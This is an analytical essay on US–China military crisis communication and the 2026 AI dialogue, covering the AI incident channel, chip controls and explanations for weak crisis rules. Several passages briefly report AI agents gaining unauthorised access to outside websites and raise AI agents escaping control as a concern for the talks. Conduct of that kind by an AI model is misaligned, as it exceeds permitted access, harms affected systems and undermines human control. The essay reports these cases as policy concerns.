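On 25 September 2024 the PLA fired an intercontinental ballistic missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, its first such test over the open ocean since 1980. The Pentagon confirmed that China had given it some advance notice and called this a step in the right direction, while Japan said it had received none. Such notice is useful because a long-range missile looks much the same on radar whether it carries a dummy or a nuclear warhead. Washington and Moscow signed an agreement in 1988 to give at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and target area of these tests. The US–China memorandum of 2014 left missile launches for later, so China's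 notice was voluntary. One notice does not establish a tacit rule, but a rule could form if both countries gave such warnings regularly and came to expect them.

Beijing still refused contact when it was displeased. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan, and in November Dong declined to meet Austin in Laos for the same reason. But the lower-level meetings continued after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Officers held MMCA sessions in Shanghai that April and in Hawaii in November. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dong in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October and announced the next day that they had agreed to set up military channels to handle problems as they arose.

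Almost eleven months later, the two militaries were still working on an agreement. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) recorded that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on "crisis communication and prevention" as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had decided to speed up this work. The ministry gave no terms or date. The Defense Telephone Link of 2008 does not oblige either side to answer an urgent call, so it matters whether the memorandum will.

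### Whether risky intercepts fell

American defence officials said in 2024 that dangerous intercepts of their aircraft had fallen since Woodside. The timing supports this, because the close intercept of a B-52 happened only three weeks before the summit. A quick fall would support Ely Ratner's claim that the earlier intercepts were a centralised campaign, since Chinese leaders could hardly have curbed them so quickly if individual pilots had been acting alone.

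Like the figures for the earlier rise, this evidence comes from American officials and doesn't include the number of flights, so intercepts may have fallen only because Chinese pilots met fewer American planes. The improvement did not extend to all of Washington's allies. In February 2025 Australia complained that a Chinese fighter had released flares close to one of its patrol aircraft over the South China Sea. Intercepts of American aircraft probably fell in 2024, but only a new count like the Pentagon's October 2023 count could show whether the fall lasted to the end of 2026.

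### AI talks in Geneva and a statement in Lima

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the Chinese account, the two delegations discussed the technology's risks, its global governance and ways to support its development, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. This account appears in *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa based on Chinese state radio. The White House said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China.

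As in the MMCA talks, the two sides had different agendas. The Americans wanted to talk about dangerous uses of AI, and the Chinese wanted to talk about the export controls Washington had imposed on advanced chips since 2022. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

After Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both accounts also said the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

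The Lima statement is only loosely a written rule, because the two governments signed nothing and published separate accounts. But the accounts matched, and the limit on nuclear use was fairly easy to recognise. That limit did not cover conventional weapons or the AI systems that might advise a leader during a nuclear alert.

### The Beijing summit and the preparations for Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that he and Xi wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, both governments had added "respect" to their texts, a term Xi regularly includes among his principles for relations between great powers. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, called the result of the May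 summit "a mutually useful ambiguity". The Americans presented it as a set of deals, while the Chinese presented it as a doctrine, and the two governments meant different things by stability.

For AI, the summit led mainly to further talks. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said it helped move AI into a more practical framework for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' views published at Stanford, called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain. On 21 July Reuters first reported plans for an official AI dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026).

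Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times said that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries that month. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, by contrast, said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him room to approve the discussions. Chan's explanation fits better with the public statements of American officials, who kept stressing that lead. AI agents built on American models had also broken into outside websites, which gave both governments a simpler reason to talk that summer.

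Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round of talks in New York shortly before Xi's visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the exchanges took place during trade consultations and describes them as candid and constructive. China's commerce ministry called them the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although their officials had discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier. Bessent said the Americans had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

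In public, Trump was still arguing against new rules. On the morning of 24 September, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that AI development must always be under human control.

### The American and Chinese texts of September 2026

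The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on Friday 25 September, and China's foreign ministry published its list the next day. The American column below follows the White House wording as it appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI, which the leaders "agreed to use" instead of "artificial intelligence" | AI throughout, with no agreement on a name |
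| Dialogue | A US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits | A China–US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
| Military crisis communication | Not in the reprinted list | A memorandum "as soon as possible" |
| Nuclear arms control | Trump called for talks between the United States, Russia and China | Not in the list |

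The two texts closely match on the dialogue and the channel but name the technology differently. According to the White House, the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" for "the applicable emerging technologies", a phrase that doesn't specify which systems it covers. Chinese officials continued to say AI, as foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun did on 28 September in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In November, Trump said that Xi liked the new term too, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report.

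The difference in names is harmless if Washington uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, but researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. An American official could argue that an accident involving an ordinary AI model was not an "SI incident", while a Chinese official could reply that it was an AI incident. The two names could therefore start a dispute over when to use the channel, whereas the two translations of Ambassador Prueher's letter in 2001 helped both governments end a dispute.

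The governments also differed on global AI governance. Guo said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for it, with the bilateral dialogue alongside. Trump had told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

### What the AI incident channel still lacks

Each text gives the AI incident channel a single sentence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The main gaps are:

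- Which incidents count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.
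- How the governments would find out. Triolo said that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home.
- Who would staff the channel. Triolo suggested technical staff, either at existing AI safety institutes or at new regulators. Sisson thought an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.
- How fast a warning must arrive and what it must contain. Neither text sets a deadline.
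- What follows an alert. Neither text requires the government that receives a warning to reply, or the one that sends it to stop the AI system involved.

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not deliberately attacked if its AI agents reached sensitive infrastructure in the other country. An immediate warning would help, but the government receiving it would still have to decide whether to believe it. Chinese leaders did not believe the American explanation of the 1999 Belgrade bombing.

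Some Chinese participants wanted firm obligations. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says that time was short in September and that the negotiators planned to take up specific problems in November. It argues that the channel cannot remain a verbal promise. It proposes that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what happens if one side does not report.

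Bessent's plans were broader but less specific. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* lists two topics he had raised: AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Reuters' report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), covers his 10 November speech in New York. In it, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

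Specialists expected modest results. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September agreements might already be close to the most the two governments could agree to. He thought cooperation was harder because China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful when relations were tense, provided both sides could protect sensitive information. A company or government may be reluctant to warn a rival about a failure if the warning also reveals what its newest system can do.

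Bessent and He had run the first round as part of their trade consultations. This arrangement could give AI regular attention from two powerful officials, but it could also tie AI to disputes over tariffs and chips. Neither official commands the armed forces that might have to respond to an apparent attack.

### The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes to Xi alone the statement that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account records one agreement by both sides, to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, but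 does not say whether the plan will cover AI.

The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, which carries a Reuters report of his interview with the television channel CNBC, he put it in three ways:

- Humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
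- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first rule would cover a drone choosing a single target. Under the third, a human might only have to approve the start of an operation, and AI systems could then choose the targets. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". A commander who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds is involved in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that the PLA wanted AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the two sides clearly defined which decisions must remain with people.

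VOA also reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. Xi's words about human control do not confirm it, because they don't specifically mention military decisions and he had said much the same in Washington in September. Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately, since Chinese officials have often left points out of published accounts and the American letters and assurances of 1995 were also private. But an understanding that appears only in one side's account gives the other side little to keep to, whereas both governments had published the narrower Lima statement.

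Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would set up broader "joint guardrails" on AI, a reversal of his position in September. KJZZ reported that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

The three-way meeting with Russian President Vladimir Putin produced the day's only joint text. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It has no clause on AI, not even the sentence on nuclear decisions that Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima. According to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, Xi urged the other two leaders to keep communication channels open and set up ways to prevent and manage crises, because mistrust could turn minor friction into a major conflict.

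### New chip controls and the November dialogue

Washington tightened its controls on AI chips in the same week, issuing Commerce Department rules on 16 November that restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in other countries' data centres, where they had been renting computing power. The rules followed allegations that chips from the American designer Nvidia had been smuggled to China. One rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chip controls.

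Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the new rules. Guo Jiakun called American controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said they ran counter to the two countries' common understandings, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. Bessent said that competition was unrelated to the understanding on military decisions.

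Even the chips that Washington allowed were not reaching China. Bessent said the Chinese were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced model they could buy with a licence, because they wanted to build their own. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China. Weak orders may have given it less reason to continue. On 20 November Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling it none.

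Both September texts included a promise of another AI exchange by the end of November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from a Taiwanese news site, says the two sides had formally confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were preparing for it as part of their trade consultations. Whether the meeting took place is unconfirmed. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, so the governments could say they had kept the promise even without a separate session. But the leaders did not publicly settle which incidents to report or who would answer the channel.

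The dispute over chips continued. On 4 December Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). The same report says the newest American restrictions had reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models, and that Alibaba was training its next model on its own chips. Beijing had also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that were trained on sensitive data and could be used for hacking. Trump and Xi were expected to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

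## Why Washington and Beijing have fewer shared rules

Washington and Beijing had many agreements by the end of 2026, but these require little of either side, and Chinese officials often leave them unused. Swaine lists seven arrangements for avoiding or handling crises that the two governments had set up by 2020, along with more than a dozen defence and security dialogues. Doshi judges most of the arrangements substantially weaker than the US–Soviet agreements they were modelled on. He adds that China also rarely uses its crisis lines with India, Japan, the Philippines or Vietnam, so the problem extends beyond its relations with the United States.

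American and Chinese writers offer six main explanations. Three concern what Beijing wants: to keep American operations near its coast risky, to keep a stronger rival guessing, and to concede nothing over Taiwan. The others are the Communist Party's slow decision-making, Chinese distrust of Washington, and the lack of a shared scare as bad as the Cuban missile crisis.

### Seatbelts for speeders

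Freeman and McFarland (2026) argue in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that Chinese leaders see hotlines and codes of conduct as protection for reckless drivers. Just as a driver who trusts his seatbelt may go faster, an American crew that trusts Chinese pilots to keep their distance may fly more often or closer to the coast.

Chinese experts say much the same. Zhou Bo, the retired PLA officer who called the maritime talks a "Catch-22", wrote in the South China Morning Post that when Americans ask Chinese ships to keep a safe distance, the answer is "You are safest when you stay away." One Chinese expert told the International Crisis Group that overly clear commitments could make American crews less restrained. Others said that the rules "provide safety" for American operations near China but do less for the PLA, which seldom operates near the United States. China's defence ministry officially took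 this position in December 2021, calling the safety of ships and aircraft "indivisible from national security" and naming American military activity as the root cause of the danger.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when this reasoning works. Suppose an accident does 50 units of harm to each side, and each American surveillance flight does 1 unit of harm to Beijing because of what the Americans learn. Without rules, 4 per cent of flights end in an accident, so each side's expected harm from accidents is 2 units per flight. With rules, the risk falls to 1 per cent and the expected harm to 0.5 units. Washington flies whenever a flight is worth more to it than its own expected harm from accidents.

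| Value of a flight to Washington | Rules in force? | Washington's net gain if it flies | Does it fly? | Result for Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | No | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | No | 0 |
| 1.5 | Yes | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 | Yes | −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 |
| 3 | No | 3 − 2 = 1 | Yes | −1 − 2 = −3 |
| 3 | Yes | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | Yes | −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 |

If a flight is worth 1.5 to Washington, it won't fly without rules because the danger is too great. With rules it would fly, so Beijing does better by refusing them. If a flight is worth 3, Washington flies either way, and Beijing halves its losses by signing. With these numbers, refusing makes sense for Beijing only when a flight is worth between 0.5 and 2. Below 0.5, Washington doesn't fly even with rules, and above 2 it flies even without them.

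The 2001 flights fit the higher value. The United States resumed flights off the Chinese coast just over five weeks after the EP-3 collision, when nobody in Washington could think the risk was small, and before the Americans could know whether Chinese pilots would be more careful. By this reasoning Beijing should have wanted rules, but it signed no rules on encounters with American forces until 2014.

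At least two explanations for the delay are consistent with the seatbelt argument. One is that rules might have led to more flights as well as safer ones. In the example, two flights with rules do Beijing 3 units of harm, the same as one flight without them, so Beijing loses by signing if rules more than double the number of flights. The Americans had already increased their flights in 2000, so this would have been a natural worry for Beijing.

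Beijing could also try to raise the risk of an accident. If aggressive intercepts pushed it above 6 per cent, the expected loss would exceed 3 and even the determined Washington of the example would stop its flights. Redden and Saunders see Chinese harassment as an attempt to do this. The tactic failed in 2001, when Admiral Blair refused to let China drive American planes away. His reaction suggests that the pressure had made each flight more valuable to Washington.

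The 2014 memorandum fits the example better because Beijing signed it knowing that surveillance would continue. The presidents had also taken a personal interest. According to a former naval officer writing for the Center for Maritime Strategy, the memorandum grew out of the Sunnylands summit of June 2013, after which the White House told the US Navy to meet PLA Navy leaders and lower tensions. But the 2015 annex let pilots put their mission ahead of safety procedures, so China had accepted rules while keeping room to make flights dangerous. The International Crisis Group calls this selective compliance and attributes it to Beijing's conflicting aims of avoiding a crisis with Washington and keeping American forces from feeling comfortable near China.

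If this is right, China's attitude should change as its own forces travel farther and need protection themselves. Redden and Saunders identify three reasons for the US–Soviet naval agreement of 1972: fear that an incident would escalate, the growing similarity of the two sides' surveillance, and the easing of relations under détente. In 2012 they found all three too weak between Washington and Beijing, but thought this might change within 10 to 15 years. Doshi was also hopeful in 2020, for much the same reason. But the surge of close intercepts began in the autumn of 2021, when China already had a much larger navy and was running surveillance in other countries' economic zones. So far, China's interest in safety far from home does not seem to have outweighed its wish to discourage flights near its coast.

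### What the weaker side gains from uncertainty

According to Freeman and McFarland, Hu Bo, a maritime specialist at Peking University, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in military strength, while the United States and China are not, so China cannot be as open in negotiating and building crisis mechanisms. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. He says Beijing puts building a retaliatory force ahead of reassuring others and keeps that force highly secret. A country with a small arsenal has good reason to hide it, since an enemy that knew where every missile was might hope to destroy them all.

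Michael Green, who advised President George W. Bush on Asia, believes that the PLA extends this thinking to everyday encounters. "They want us to be anxious and nervous," he told The Christian Science Monitor. *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a 2026 Quincy Institute manual for American officials, offers some support for this view. It draws on a long project led by Swaine and mentions an argument within the PLA that keeping Washington uncertain helps to deter it. In the Monitor article, Victor Cha, an Asia specialist at CSIS, said he did not think the Chinese were being unpredictable on purpose. He blamed officials' fear of taking bad news to their superiors.

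Secrecy explains the lack of nuclear agreements better than it explains the lack of rules at sea. A treaty that limits missiles requires each side to reveal something about them, whereas a promise to stay 150 metres from another aircraft reveals only the aircraft's position, which radar operators on both sides already know.

The comparison with Moscow also weakens Hu's argument. The Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States when it signed the hotline agreement in 1963, and its navy was still weaker than the US Navy in 1972. It was catching up, and perhaps the prospect of equality was enough to make it accept rules. If so, China's growing strength should have made it more willing to accept them too, as Doshi expected would happen once Beijing no longer feared exposing its weakness.

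As China's military has grown stronger, Beijing has had less to hide, but also less need for rules that once protected it. In 2024 it gave Washington advance notice of a long-range missile test, as a more confident military might. Two years earlier it had abandoned the median line in the Taiwan Strait, a rule it had kept while its air force was weak.

### Taiwan and sovereignty

Because Beijing claims Taiwan, an agreement with Washington on how American forces should behave around the island could look like Chinese permission for them to be there. The Quincy Institute's manual describes a clash between two principles that neither government will readily bargain over. Chinese leaders tie the island to national sovereignty and the Communist Party's right to rule, while many people in Washington tie it to the credibility of American alliances.

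Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist quoted by the International Crisis Group, doubts that Chinese leaders accept the principle of early and clear communication in a crisis when territory is at stake. They may reason that a foreign force acting illegitimately so close to China caused the trouble, and that it is not Beijing's job to start the conversation.

Zhou Bo writes that Washington and Moscow, by comparison, had clearly defined spheres of influence during the Cold War, which helped them avoid direct confrontation. That was true in much of Europe, where a fortified border separated their armies, but less so in Berlin, where they argued for years over access to the city, and in Cuba, where the Soviet Union placed missiles in what Americans considered their own neighbourhood.

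A dispute over sovereignty makes written rules hard to reach, but tacit rules are still possible as long as both sides benefit from them. For decades, China kept to the median line in the Taiwan Strait, an unwritten limit, while insisting that Taiwan was its own.

China has also written rules for disputed territory. Witherspoon and colleagues observe that it has used confidence-building measures mainly to manage border disputes with its neighbours. In 1993, for example, it signed an agreement with India on keeping the peace along their disputed frontier. Beijing recognises India as a state with a border to discuss, but it does not recognise Taiwan as a state or accept that the United States has any standing in the dispute over the island.

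Many encounters between American and Chinese forces happen far from Taiwan. The EP-3 and *Impeccable* incidents took place off Hainan, whose ownership nobody disputes, in waters where China claims economic rights and security interests. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was also unrelated to Taiwan. Sovereignty is disputed, however, around the Paracel and Spratly Islands. In one exercise, retired officials and scholars from both countries imagined that a collision had left an American warship aground in the Paracels. The Chinese team treated the site as sovereign waters and the American team as high seas. Both sent ships and aircraft with directly opposed orders before they found a compromise.

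Other simulations suggest a narrower rule that Beijing might accept. According to the Quincy Institute, Chinese players would let foreigners search for missing crews in waters that China claims, but would not let them recover an aircraft or a ship. China acted similarly in 2001, when it released the crew after eleven days but kept the plane until July.

### Party control and slow decisions

Beijing's silence may sometimes result from how its bureaucracy works rather than from strategy. Freeman and McFarland describe a Chinese system in which orders travel down more easily than information travels up. A junior official who speaks directly to a foreign government risks being accused of foreign influence, so nobody wants to talk until the leadership has chosen a response. According to the International Crisis Group, an American request on the Defense Telephone Link goes to an office of the Central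 Military Commission, which must approve the call, rather than directly to the officer the Americans want to reach.

The Quincy Institute's manual, which relies on simulations as well as past crises, describes what Chinese leaders discuss before they respond. They ask who is to blame, whether the event could be an accident, how close it was to Chinese territory or to an important political date, and whether the other side is overreacting. They then decide what position to take and how they want the crisis to end. Until they have done so, nobody in Beijing has anything to say if Washington calls.

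Slow decision-making fits the first twelve hours of silence in 2001 well and could also account for the 24-hour delay over the *Impeccable* in 2009, but it explains the longer silences poorly. Admiral Aquilino asked to speak to Chinese commanders for two and a half years without success, far longer than any committee needs to agree on a position. Slow decision-making also does not explain why Wei Fenghe turned Austin down outright in 2023, or why Jiang Zemin could speak to Boris Yeltsin but not to Bill Clinton in 1999.

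The Soviet Communist Party also kept firm control of its armed forces, yet Alexei Kosygin exchanged messages with Lyndon Johnson throughout the war of June 1967. The equipment may explain part of the difference between Moscow and Beijing. Kosygin had a teleprinter, so he and his colleagues could draft an answer together, while a Chinese leader on the telephone has to respond alone and at once. Freeman and McFarland cite a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, for a text-based line between Washington and Beijing. A duty officer in Beijing could confirm to Washington that a message had arrived without having to answer it.

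It is unclear whether Xi Jinping's dominance helps. Doshi thought a leader with firmer control of the PLA might trust it to talk to foreigners. The Quincy Institute thinks decisions have probably become quicker and better coordinated, and reports that senior leaders can now watch live video from an incident. But it warns that Xi's purges make subordinates less willing to disagree with him or join talks that could look like a concession. The refusals of 2022 and 2023 came when Xi was already dominant, so firmer control had not made contact with Washington easier.

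### Distrust of Washington and calls as pressure

Chinese officials have specific reasons to doubt American promises, the best documented being Clinton's 1995 reversal over Lee Teng-hui's visa. Witherspoon and colleagues also suggest a deeper difference. A Chinese scholar of language told them that a Western bank lends against a borrower's assets and relies on the courts to enforce the contract, while the private banks of Ming-dynasty China lent on a borrower's reputation. By this account, American officials sign agreements to create trust, while Chinese officials expect to see trustworthy behaviour before they sign.

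The contrast is suggestive, but it rests on a few anonymous scholars, and Witherspoon and colleagues caution that Chinese thinking is not uniform. Washington and Moscow also distrusted each other, and partly for that reason they wrote rules and checked on each other with satellites and yearly reviews. China signed its border agreement with India three decades after the two had fought a war. A government that distrusts the other side may demand better proof of compliance, but it can still sign an agreement.

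Distrust can also keep a message from being believed when a call does go through. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American officials repeatedly showed the Chinese accurate intelligence on the Russian build-up. The International Crisis Group, citing press reports, says the Chinese suspected an attempt to divide Beijing from Moscow.

Chinese leaders may also see calls as a form of pressure. The International Crisis Group reports that they might regard making the first call as accepting responsibility, and so leave it to the side they blame. This could explain why they do not call Washington, but not why they do not answer when Washington calls. The Quincy Institute offers a reason for this that American officials have been slow to consider. A president who calls before Chinese leaders have agreed on what happened can push his counterpart into an accusing speech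 that is hard to back down from. By Green's count, Bush tried to reach Jiang twelve times in 2001, and those attempts may have been well meant but too early.

Freeman and McFarland go further and argue that Beijing sees a crisis as a chance to gain something. Chinese military writers discuss crises as opportunities to show resolve and build up bargaining power, and a quick reassuring call would give up some of that leverage. A 2020 PLA textbook quoted by the International Crisis Group includes the chance to "find out their opponents' cards" among these opportunities. The Crisis Group's American interviewees admitted that officials in Washington sometimes look for advantages in a crisis too. In 1999 Jiang took Clinton's call only after Clinton had apologised in public, which fits the bargaining explanation but fits slow consensus-building and anger equally well.

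Washington has also contributed to the bad record. Doshi criticises it for swinging between giving China more access than it got in return and cutting off exchanges altogether. In 2018 Washington imposed sanctions on the PLA for buying Russian weapons, and Beijing responded by calling off talks between the two joint staffs. Some American officials have also lost interest in dialogue, complaining that Chinese delegates read out prepared points, are too junior and produce no results. Pedrozo's case against a naval agreement is another example of American reluctance.

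### No Cuban missile crisis

Green notes that Washington and Moscow became convinced they needed open lines of communication only after the Cuban missile crisis brought them to the edge of nuclear war in 1962. He worries that it may take a similar scare to persuade Beijing. Witherspoon and colleagues agree that the superpowers made no serious effort to reduce nuclear risk until after that crisis.

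The dates support this for the hotline, which the two governments agreed on eight months after the crisis. The naval agreement is harder to connect with Cuba because it came almost ten years later and the growth of the Soviet fleet is a more direct cause.

Chinese leaders may also see less need to learn from a scare. Witherspoon and colleagues find a tendency in Chinese thinking to treat the risk of accidental escalation as negligible, and Redden and Saunders report that Chinese officers considered it limited and manageable. A government that does not expect an accident to lead to war will see little reason to give up useful pressure to prevent accidents. Chinese experts assured the International Crisis Group that Beijing would answer the phone in a "real crisis", which implies that they did not consider the embassy bombing or the EP-3 collision real crises.

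The scare that led to General Milley's first call to General Li in October 2020 was the closest thing to a test. People in Beijing had begun to fear an American attack on Chinese outposts in the Spratly Islands. Unofficial contacts passed these fears to the Pentagon, and Chinese officials told the Americans that American reassurances were extremely important. That month, the two militaries also held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communications. Zhou Bo noted that it was the first time they had discussed a "crisis" rather than "accidents".

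Fear brought the two sides closer only briefly. The working group had not met again by the spring of 2022, and that August China cancelled most of its military talks with the United States. Perhaps the effect was brief because only Beijing had been frightened. In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev had both faced the prospect of nuclear war, so both had reason to change how they communicated. Contacts may also have been improving before the scare. The Pentagon counted two high-level calls on the Defense Telephone Link in 2017, three in 2018, six in 2019 and seven in 2020.

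Even if a shared scare led to better rules, it would be a dangerous way to get them. Freeman and McFarland call waiting for one a gamble. The Cuban missile crisis looks like a useful lesson because the two leaders found a way out, but nobody knows how often a similar crisis would end so well.

### Whether fewer rules meant more deaths

Washington and Moscow did much worse than Washington and Beijing by one measure, the number of people killed in encounters between their forces, although all six explanations assume that they did better. Redden and Saunders mention losses of aircraft and personnel in the years before the 1972 agreement. Soviet fighters attacked American aircraft repeatedly. In April 1950 they shot down a navy patrol plane over the Baltic with ten men aboard, and in September 1958 they shot down a C-130 that had strayed over Soviet Armenia, killing all seventeen of its crew.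 Since 1995, encounters between American and Chinese ships and aircraft have killed one person, the fighter pilot Wang Wei. The Belgrade bombing killed three more Chinese, but it was a targeting mistake in the war against Yugoslavia.

Washington and Beijing were not especially slow to sign agreements either. The United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years from the end of the Second World War to set up a hotline and 27 to agree on rules for encounters at sea. Counting from the missile crisis of 1995, Washington and Beijing took three years and 19 years for the same two steps. The starting point is somewhat arbitrary, and the US–China agreements were weaker. Still, the US–Soviet record on encounters at sea and in the air looked no better in 1970 than the US–China record did in 2010.

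Several things may explain why fewer people have died than in the early Cold War. American planes sometimes flew inside Soviet airspace then, while those off China usually stay outside the 12-mile limit. American and Chinese leaders have also known from the start how destructive a nuclear war would be. Luck played a part too, since the 2001 collision would have killed 25 people instead of one if the EP-3's pilot had not recovered control.

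The lack of deaths may help explain the lack of rules, because leaders seldom use political capital to prevent accidents that hardly ever kill anyone. But deaths alone did not quickly produce rules between Washington and Moscow, whose naval agreement came 22 years after the shootdown over the Baltic.

The evidence shows that American and Chinese officials have fewer binding rules, and that Chinese officials use the existing channels less in a crisis than Soviet leaders used theirs, but it does not show that this has made US–China encounters deadlier.

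### How much a handful of cases can prove

Nobody can tell how much each of the six explanations mattered, because only about seven episodes are well documented and most of them fit several explanations at once. The episodes are the missile crisis, the embassy bombing, the EP-3 collision, the *Impeccable* incident, the scare of 2020, Nancy Pelosi's visit and the balloon. Jiang's five days of silence in 1999, for example, could reflect slow consensus, distrust, bargaining or all three.

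A single clear case can still disprove a sweeping claim. Li's conversations with Milley disproved the idea that Chinese officers never talk during a scare. Wei's refusal in 2023 shows that slow procedure was not the only obstacle. China also signed an agreement in 2014, so its fear of encouraging American flights did not rule out every agreement.

Claims about Chinese motives are the least certain. The Quincy Institute describes Beijing's crisis decision-making as "only dimly understood". The International Crisis Group interviewed Chinese experts by telephone and video and named none of them. Most had ties to government or military institutes. They may have believed what they said, but an analyst in that position would also find it easier to cite a principled objection to American patrols than to admit that nobody in Beijing had known what to do. Americans know when they called and how long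 they waited, but they mostly have to infer why nobody answered, and those who made the calls may be inclined to see that as an insult.

Another possible cause, outside the usual six, is that American and Chinese officials argue over incidents in public more often than the American and Soviet navies did. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, American naval staff had a stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" for papers they took to the yearly reviews with the Soviet navy. Officers could admit a mistake there without reading about it in a newspaper. In October 2023, by contrast, the American and Chinese sides each released videos of the other's conduct. A Chinese officer who might concede in private that a pilot had flown too close has little reason to do so once the footage is on television.

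### Swaine's proposals and their critics

Swaine has spent more than 15 years running crisis simulations and discussions with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. His Chinese partner is a foundation connected with the PLA, and US military bodies funded the American side. He concludes that hotlines and rules for pilots are too narrow, because they do nothing to prepare the leaders who would make the main decisions. His 2024 paper and the Quincy Institute's manual recommend several additions:

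- A dialogue in two tiers. Senior civilians and officers would discuss the policies that cause crises, and a lower group would work on ways to control a crisis once it began.
- Voluntary guidelines for leaders, such as pursuing limited aims, avoiding ultimatums and escalating slowly.
- A "non-conversation" channel, in which one or two trusted people on each side, preferably former officials, could speak frankly without committing their governments.
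- A standing group of trained crisis managers to advise each country's leaders.
- Links between operational headquarters, staffed day and night.

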